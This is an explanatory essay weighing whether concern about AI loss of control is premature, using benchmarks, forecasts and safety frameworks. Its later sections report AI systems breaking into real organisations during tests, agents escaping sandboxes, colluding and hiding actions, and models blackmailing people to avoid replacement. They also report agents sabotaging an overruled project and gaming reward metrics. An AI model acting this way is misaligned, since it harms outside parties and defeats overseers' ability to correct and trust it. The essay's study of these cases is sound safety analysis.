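| 0 | 1 | No number is enough |
| Any value | 3 | 0 |

Ng's view implies that e is close to zero. In that case early research is a waste, but waiting is safe only if an emergency programme could go several times faster than normal work. Otherwise the research would be finished too late whether or not it started early, and the only remaining remedy would be to delay the danger. Russell's view holds only if e is clearly above zero. In 2015 neither side had much evidence about e, because hardly anyone had tried early research.

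### Working on small versions of the problem

In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They tried to make early work useful by choosing five problems that already occurred in a mild form in existing machine learning, so that researchers could run experiments on them. Their co-author Chris Olah announced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016). He wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and described the five problems as "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems.

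Olah illustrates them with a cleaning robot or a factory. Several have since turned up in translation.

| Problem | Olah's example | In machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster | No close match, since a translator only produces text |
| Reward hacking | It covers a mess with something it can't see through | Output in the wrong language that scores well on MetricX |
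| Scalable oversight | It has to learn from feedback that people can't give very often | Judging translations from a language that nobody can read |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | No close match, since a bad translation in training harms nobody |
| Distributional shift | Habits learned in a factory may not be safe in an office | Doomsday warnings in response to "dog" typed 19 times |

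Reward hacking was indeed a minor issue for machine translation systems at the time, because training could barely push them towards any reward. By 2026 it had become serious, as Liu and colleagues found with MetricX. The problem raised in the 2016 paper did grow as training methods improved.

It is harder to show that early research helped to solve the problem, because any competent engineer might have thought of penalising output in the wrong language without reading that research.

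Research on human feedback is a better example. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper, led a project the following year in which people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, although nobody had written a formula for a good backflip. OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT to follow instructions. So some early safety work was productive, and e was not zero. But this method also made language models much more useful, which attracted money and probably brought more powerful systems closer. Safety research of this kind can reduce both the time needed to make powerful systems safe and the time available to do it.

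Ng's complaint about misallocated resources would have been serious if AI safety research had been a vast programme. But the field probably had fewer than a hundred full-time researchers in 2016, and their work did not prevent anybody from preparing for job losses.

### Would anyone recognise the warning?

The timing argument depends on people recognizing a warning when they see one. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Of the people who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

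Yudkowsky argued that people look to each other to decide whether a situation is an emergency, while everyone tries to appear calm. A fire alarm helps because it makes leaving the building socially acceptable, even though smoke may be better evidence of fire. He argued that there would be no such alarm for AI, and that respected people would keep saying the danger was decades away despite the warning signs. He also argued that even the people closest to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903.

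He also described a conference panel on which most of the experts agreed that human-level AI was far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one suggested that no program would get 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A translator into French has to work this out too, because the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine. The prediction only just held, as a language model scored about 90 per cent in 2019.

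Yudkowsky was too pessimistic in one respect, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 did serve as an alarm for some people, including Hofstadter. The clearest case is Yoshua Bengio, who had introduced attention with Kyunghyun Cho and Dzmitry Bahdanau. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), he answers a sceptic who asks whether anyone could have worked out safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers. Bengio writes that he used to think exactly this way, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to shorten his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20.

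That revision makes a great difference if preparation takes 15 years. On his old estimate, people who started at once would finish before the earliest likely date. On the new one, they would finish in 2038, after most of the range from 2028 to 2043 had passed. Etzioni took Yudkowsky's challenge seriously and proposed some specific warning signs of his own.

### Where they stand now

Bengio breaks his concern into four probabilities, which makes it easier to see where other experts differ from him. P(A) is the chance that within ten years people know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company could afford. If so, P(B) is the chance that someone deliberately directs it towards catastrophe, and P(C) the chance that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P(D) is the chance that existing defences hold anyway. The risk is then roughly

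P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

With invented values of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, this gives 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.014, or 1.4 per cent. Someone who is fairly optimistic about every step can still arrive at a risk that would be unacceptable for a power station.

Ng's own figure is far lower. He told a US Senate forum in December 2023 that AI had roughly a one in 10 million chance of causing human extinction over a century, according to Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*. Extinction is a narrower outcome than the catastrophes Bengio has in mind, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. With the first three values above, the defences would have to fail less than once in a million times to give Ng's figure. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at one in a million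 per century, ten times Ng's figure for AI.

Ng has not changed his view since. In September 2026 he called the warnings "much more science fiction than science" and accused the industry of stirring up fear to win publicity and shape regulation. Constantin reports that Ng blamed the same motives for the latest wave of alarm, which began when an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest. Constantin found that people were imitating one another, but found no coordinated campaign. Constantin also points out that the European Union's AI Act lists loss of control alongside the engineering risks that Ng thinks deserve priority.

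Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, sees a "0% chance" of AI doomsday and suspects that the people calling for a slowdown have their own reasons, according to *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (Hong, 2026). Huang's motives can be questioned too, since Nvidia would lose a great deal of money in a slowdown, but either side's motives are weak evidence about the size of the risk.

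Cho and Bengio responded differently to the same systems. In a June 2023 interview with the news site VentureBeat, Cho said he was disappointed by the debate about extinction, which he thought distracted people from AI's present harms and benefits. He also objected to treating a few famous scientists as heroes whose warnings everyone should accept. In 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. The two men had worked closely together and knew the technology equally well, so technical knowledge alone evidently doesn't settle the question.

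The most developed sceptical position today no longer relies on AI being weak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate, superintelligent species. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how fast AI transforms society. If AI discovers a promising drug, for example, clinical trials still take years.

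They do not conclude that it is safe to wait. They want a wide range of defences, including alignment, and think society's ability to withstand shocks is the most neglected. They also plan to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended research, to get early warning of self-improvement. In terms of the timing argument, they expect a larger W than most worried researchers do. This is plausible for harms that depend on wide adoption, but less reassuring about an agent inside an AI company, which would not have to wait for hospitals or regulators to change.

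Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has been on the worried side since 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems*. He had worked with Ng before that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he refers back to the 2016 paper and argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. He thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he now wants to slow it down.

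By then, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

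Forecasters at the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but doubted that the delay would gain much time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in their model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic kept this up, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later in the forecasters' model.

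Lifland and Amodei disagree most about P. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and puts little emphasis on international agreement. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping with the safety research. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so he doubts the United States could gain enough time without an agreement with China.

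## What measurements would show the worry to be premature or pressing?

Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long safeguards will take to develop, which nobody can measure in advance. It is easier to measure how close AI systems have come to the four properties behind the fear of losing control: generality, acting over many steps, resisting correction and helping to improve themselves. But measurements rarely settle an argument unless people have said beforehand which results would change their minds.

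Cremer and Whittlestone's *Artificial Canaries* (2021) proposed a method for choosing early warning signs of major progress in AI. In a later book version, they call the method a prototype and try it on two cases: AI that could undermine democracy, and progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

A useful indicator must be specified in advance, because otherwise sceptics can dismiss each new success as easy and worriers can call it ominous. It must also be a prediction that could prove false, such as "by the end of 2026, an agent will manage half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours". "AI will become very powerful" is too vague to be easily proved wrong. Finally, the indicator should track at least one of the four properties. BLEU scores don't, because a translator could get a perfect score without having any of them.

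### Etzioni's canaries

Oren Etzioni published his warning signs in a 2020 article, which *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints with a point-by-point reply. He called them canaries, after the birds that gave miners early warning of gas. He ruled out victories at games such as Go because people had done most of the work of framing the problem. He also ruled out the Turing test, in which a person tries to tell a computer from a human by talking to both. He thought a machine able to pass it would already have reached human level, so the warning would come too late.

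AI can now clearly hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic, which was one of Etzioni's four canaries. He had told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." Current language models handle such questions easily. In a short Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran in 2025, people chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model playing a persona, and picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Few people would say that GPT-4.5 had reached human level in general, so passing at least this short version of the test is a poor sign of human-level AI.

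Self-driving cars are harder to judge. By 2025 Waymo, a sister company of Google, was running driverless taxis in several American cities, and its own studies reported fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. But the cars stayed within areas the company had prepared for, and Etzioni's criterion was human-level driving.

AI doctors, his third canary, also meet only part of his standard. In a study published in 2025, Google researchers had actors describe symptoms by text chat to a program called AMIE and to primary-care doctors. Specialists rated the program higher than the doctors on most measures, including the accuracy of its diagnoses. Etzioni had asked for much more, including the ability to consult other doctors and handle unexpected situations across the whole job.

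The remaining canary, or warning sign, is a machine that frames its own learning problems. People do this: a teenager who wants independence, for example, decides to learn to drive, notices that parallel parking needs work, and practises it. The *Absolute Zero* model sets its own exercises, but people chose the three kinds of exercise and the reward, so it frames only part of the problem itself.

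Etzioni thought that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide on red lines. According to the reply, his canaries would be good signs of approaching human-level AI, which is why it would be unwise to wait for them. It compares waiting to funding pandemic preparation only after a local epidemic has started to spread. If the conversation canary collapsed with ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers have had four years, and a dependable off-switch for a capable agent is still a research problem.

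Etzioni also compared planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell justifies believing in God. The reply argues that people buy house insurance and wear seatbelts against smaller risks. This argument is fair if catastrophe is that likely, but Ng and Bengio disagree about how likely it is.

None of the four canaries tracks resistance to correction. All of them could die without showing whether people can still switch the system off.

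### Experts forecast translation fairly well

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach a long list of milestones. The researchers predicted that AI would outperform people at translation by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027 and surgery by 2053. They gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 45 years.

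The standard for translation was fairly low. The system had to match an untrained person fluent in both languages, on most kinds of text in most popular languages. The strong results of general models at WMT suggest that the forecast was about right by that standard. Poor translation into Dinka doesn't count against it, because Dinka is not a popular language. The same researchers expected AI to take longer to write passable essays than it did, since ChatGPT was writing them in late 2022.

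Repeating the question in 2019 did not produce a firmer date. In the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), nine researchers estimated when there would be a 50% chance of human-level translation. The median estimate was ten years, or 2029, and individual estimates ranged from one year to 200.

Even a perfect forecast of the milestone would have revealed little about safety, because a dedicated translator and a general-purpose model can reach the same score. A dedicated translator would have been the bounded tool that Drexler described, but general-purpose models now lead. The kind of system that achieved the score therefore matters more than the score.

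### Seconds per word

The translation company Translated made a bolder claim for translation as a yardstick, based on how long professional translators spend checking and correcting each word of machine output. According to The Next Web (2023), the average fell from about 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in early 2023. The company expected it to reach 1 second in around five years, when correcting a machine's translation would take no longer than correcting a top professional's.

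Translated (2022) presented trends in machine translation as a measure of how fast AI is approaching "singularity". MultiLingual's *Translated Measured the Speed to Singularity in AI Using Trends in MT* (2022) defines the word as the point at which AI equals human intelligence, and puts the data set at 2 billion corrections. In Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, its chief executive, Marco Trombetti, justified using translation to measure progress towards human-level intelligence by calling language "the most natural thing for humans".

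The data are valuable, because they come from real work and cover many years. The forecast depends on drawing a straight line through them:

seconds per word ≈ 3.5 − 0.2 × (years since 2015)

This line reaches 1 second in about 2028, but it also reaches zero in about 2033 and then goes negative, so the trend can't stay linear. If editing time had been falling by a constant percentage each year, it would reach 1 second only in the early 2030s. Logrus Global's *The path to signularity is not linear*, from a rival company, makes a similar objection and expects further progress to become increasingly hard.

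A better curve would not fix the larger problem, which is extrapolating from one task to all of them. Chess programs surpassed the best human players in the 1990s, but that did not show when a program would be able to translate. Editing time can also fall because translators overlook errors, such as the invented phrase "North Korea's", and so spend no time correcting them.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

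METR's time horizon is a much better indicator, because it tracks whether agents can complete work with many steps. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which uses software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The agent then tries each task six times.

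METR fits a curve to the results for each model. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here t is the human time and p is the model's chance of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is

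t = 2^(α/β)

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. Suppose that β is 0.6 (an invented but plausible value). Then α is 4.26 with t in minutes, and the curve predicts these success rates:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 86% |
| 34 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour 9 minutes | 65% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
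| 4 hours 34 minutes | 35% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 23% |

The 50% figure refers to how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the length of time an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so GPT-5 might need far less than two hours for a task that takes a person two hours. Its success rate also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

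Anyone who wants to rely on an agent will care more about its horizon at a higher success rate. With the numbers above, the horizon for 80 per cent success is 28 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in May 2026 METR put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success but about 1.5 hours for 80 per cent.

### From four minutes to a working week

On the revised tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4, from 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, has one of 5 hours 20 minutes. By May 2026 METR considered readings above 16 hours unreliable because it had too few hard tasks. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November.

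*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or rising tenfold in a year. When METR introduced this measure in March 2025, the length was doubling about every seven months, or rising a little over threefold in a year.

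*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a January 2026 forecast that we can check against measurements. Cotra's middle estimate for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of more than about 40, roughly a work week. A reading below 15 hours this December would have been good evidence that progress was slowing, but within weeks of the forecast METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. That estimate was very rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

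### How far to trust the time horizon

The human times are the weakest part of the data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January set that take eight hours or more, and estimated the other times. Revising the tasks and testing software alone raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about four months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months. The doubling time could still change if METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are.

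Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that there could be more ranges among longer tasks where difficulty barely changes or rises steeply with length.

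Cheating also inflates the scores. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. METR checks for this and corrects scores by hand.

These criticisms are about measuring performance on tasks that a program can grade. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers, which is a much broader claim. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that agents do substantially worse when people grade the whole result than when an automatic test does.

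Company data suggest that agents' time horizons are far shorter on real research tasks than METR's trend implies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at the research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google hand to agents. Extrapolating METR's trend gave September's best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. The horizon was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google, so the extrapolated figure was 133 and 177 times as long. Naam derived the 26.7 hours by converting scores on another index, so it isn't METR's own measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. Still, neither point seems likely to explain a hundredfold gap on its own.

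### Work that needs judgement

METR's November update included some tasks without a clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is part of framing a learning problem, so Etzioni's first warning sign has not yet appeared.

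METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, because people have to grade the results and can disagree.

Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capability.

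These are the best current reasons for caution about what AI can do. They count most against rapid self-improvement, which probably requires good judgement about what to try next. They are less reassuring about an agent that disables a monitor or copies itself to another computer, because the agent can check whether either attempt worked, and agents are strongest at tasks whose results they can check.

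### Breadth, and tests that run out

Humanity's Last Exam tests models on expert questions from many disciplines. The best model scored 8 per cent on the full set when Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025). Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

The rise in scores is a little less dramatic than it looks. The first scores were low partly because the test's makers had removed questions that models could answer at the time, and Fable 5.2 used tools. The ninefold increase also doesn't mean the model is nine times as capable, because nobody knows how much harder the remaining questions are. But a single general-purpose model now answers most of the questions on a test designed to be too hard for earlier models, across subjects that no one person has mastered. Anyone who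 believed in early 2025 that these systems would stay narrow should have expected a much lower score.

Scores on other tests of breadth are now close to the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which measures how efficiently a system learns to handle unfamiliar environments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent. Astra also scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Once every good model passes a test, its results can no longer help show whether the worry is premature or pressing.

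Abilities remain uneven even within the same set of results. Astra scored lower than Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, 57.2 per cent against 65.0, but higher on FrontierMath. It had the top score on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, but that score was only 41.4 per cent.

Open problems in mathematics are harder to exhaust, and their answers cannot have been leaked. OpenAI's announcement describes how Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The best earlier bound was 240. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a famous problem about the limits of efficient calculation, which Scott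 Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared the same month.

These results show that such systems can do more than recombine known answers. They are weaker evidence of how general the systems are, because mathematics is the clearest example of a subject where a program can check the work.

### When a test result triggers a safeguard

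Most test scores have no consequences, but in a safety framework, a developer lists dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to certain precautions if a model turns out to have them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development.

GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI first ran it without its usual safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5 per cent. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from flaws at most three months old. Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent, and during the test Astra found and used two previously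 unknown flaws. Experts then confirmed that it could break into well-protected browsers and operating systems.

The threshold led OpenAI to restrict the model rather than withhold it. Astra will review and patch code but won't write working attacks, and automatic monitors check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI admits that these checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met only if the pace of progress doubles and, as Cotra explains, AI is plausibly the cause rather than more computing power. Anyone could in principle check the pace, but the company has considerable discretion in judging the cause.

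Such thresholds are good indicators in most respects, because developers write them down beforehand and a model can fall on either side of them. But the company that sets the threshold usually also runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed it, and loses money if the precautions delay a release. Outside testing helps less when the company can redact the evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

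Thresholds also measure mainly what a model can do, whereas resistance to correction depends on what it tends to do, which needs a different kind of test. In one such test, OpenAI gave models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible to complete within the permitted limits. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, so it is harder to know why the model behaved well.

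### The readings in late 2026

The last column gives the result that would have supported the view that it is too early to worry about losing control.

| Indicator | Property it tracks | Present reading | Reading that would have supported "too early" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etzioni's canaries | Generality | Conversation met; driving, medicine and framing of learning problems partly met | None met |
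| Translation quality and editing time | None directly | General models lead; small languages still poor | None, since a perfect translator could be a bounded tool |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Acting over many steps | About a work week, doubling every 3.6 months | A plateau at minutes or a few hours |
| Agents on companies' own research tasks | Acting over many steps | 80% horizon of about 10 minutes, by Naam's figures | Much the same as now |
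| Epoch AI's office tasks | Generality | None of six models met the employee standard | The same as now |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Generality | 74.2%, up from 8% | Little change since early 2025 |
| Open mathematical problems | Generality, where a program can check the work | Several famous problems solved | Success only on exercises with known answers |
| Designing tests of AI | Self-improvement | None useful to METR's staff, but ratings rising | No useful designs and no rise in ratings |
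| Speed of AI progress at Anthropic | Self-improvement | 1.9 times the earlier rate, by METR's estimate | No acceleration beyond what computing power explains |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold | Skills useful for escaping control | Critical | Below High |
| Exceeding permitted limits in a hacking test | Resistance to correction | 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0% for GPT-6 Astra | Near 0% for every capable model, in tests and in use |

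## Do today's general-purpose systems behave as safety researchers feared?

Nearly all of those indicators measure ability rather than conduct. Safety researchers feared that systems would go beyond their instructions, hide what they had done and resist correction. By late 2026, some agents had interfered with real organisations' computers without permission, and researchers had put many models into fictional situations designed to elicit such behaviour. Real incidents prove that the behaviour can occur outside a laboratory, but their causes are usually hard to establish. Researchers can change one thing at a time in a staged experiment, though the situation may be too contrived for the result to be a good guide to ordinary use.

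### Security tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. Each began as a test in which a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a mock network. The testers told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to released versions.

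In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic thinks that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a real company's database. PyPI removed the software within an hour.

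Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures. The models seemed to have attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation. The company's fuller study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, reached a harsher conclusion. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output that the model had received during the incident, one piece at a time and without the rest of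 the session. The copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's written reasoning had clearly identified such output as real in only three places, about 1 per cent of its actions. Elsewhere, for example, it described security scanners that installed its software as scripted actors in the exercise.

Anthropic calls this fault biased reasoning and the other recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when doing so could cause harm. Opus 4.7 is the clearer example of recklessness, because it correctly concluded that the company was real but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise allowed an attack on it. Anthropic judged both faults to be a narrow kind of misalignment. It found no sign that the models had concealed their actions, worked with other agents or pursued anything besides the exercise.

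It is hard to say how common this behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no other case as serious. But only 9.2 million of them showed signs of internet access, and many had nothing to do with hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left the internet connected when it tested Mythos 5. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The behaviour may therefore be rare mainly because models seldom have the opportunity.

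### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. According to the company's August account, summarised in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), agents had escaped from restricted test environments, collaborated with one another and tampered with OpenAI's systems. Unlike Anthropic's models, some had tried to conceal their behaviour. The incidents culminated in July in a breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

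The figure of 19 covers only what OpenAI chose to publish. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found traces of the agents on other websites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. The agents had exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites while working on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. They had also made over 15,000 edits to a German wiki about coding. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI knew about the German case but did not disclose it because it was similar to incidents it had already shared. The company then said that it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents.

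In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, on 18 June without an account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Three other government systems may also have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

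According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, when it reviewed old training and testing activity after the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed a public government inbox. Officials read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI later said it should have shared its early findings sooner. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

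OpenAI's email named a statistics page and a data report. This fits an agent collecting figures for a task better than one trying to do damage, though it doesn't prove either. People could still act once they knew about the breach, so it doesn't amount to loss of control. But they didn't know for about eight weeks, and no one could correct the agent until then. The case provides no evidence about resistance to correction, because nobody tried to stop the agent.

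Most of these incidents happened while companies were training or testing models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one from ordinary use. A volunteer who maintained matplotlib, a popular programming library, rejected an agent's proposed change to the code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

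METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects such cases and leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened in real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three came from OpenAI. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how its models behave.

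### Blackmail in a fictional office

Staged experiments had produced alarming behaviour before these incidents came to light. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. The emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and that he was having an affair. In the main version, the firm's new direction also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

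In the study's control condition, the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, and the blackmail almost disappeared. This shows that the pressure in the scenario caused the behaviour, but not how often a model would face such pressure in real use. The researchers had removed the easier alternatives to blackmail, and they had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

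They also compared runs by what Claude Opus 4 wrote about its situation. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the view that models misbehave only because they recognise the scenario as fiction.

Anthropic has since reported much better results on the original blackmail tests, so Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in July 2026. In one scenario, an agent works for an AI company on a project that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent has already objected on the model's behalf, but the project leader has overruled it and restricted what it can post.

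| Model | Secret sabotage, of 20 runs | Open interference, of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 | 3 |

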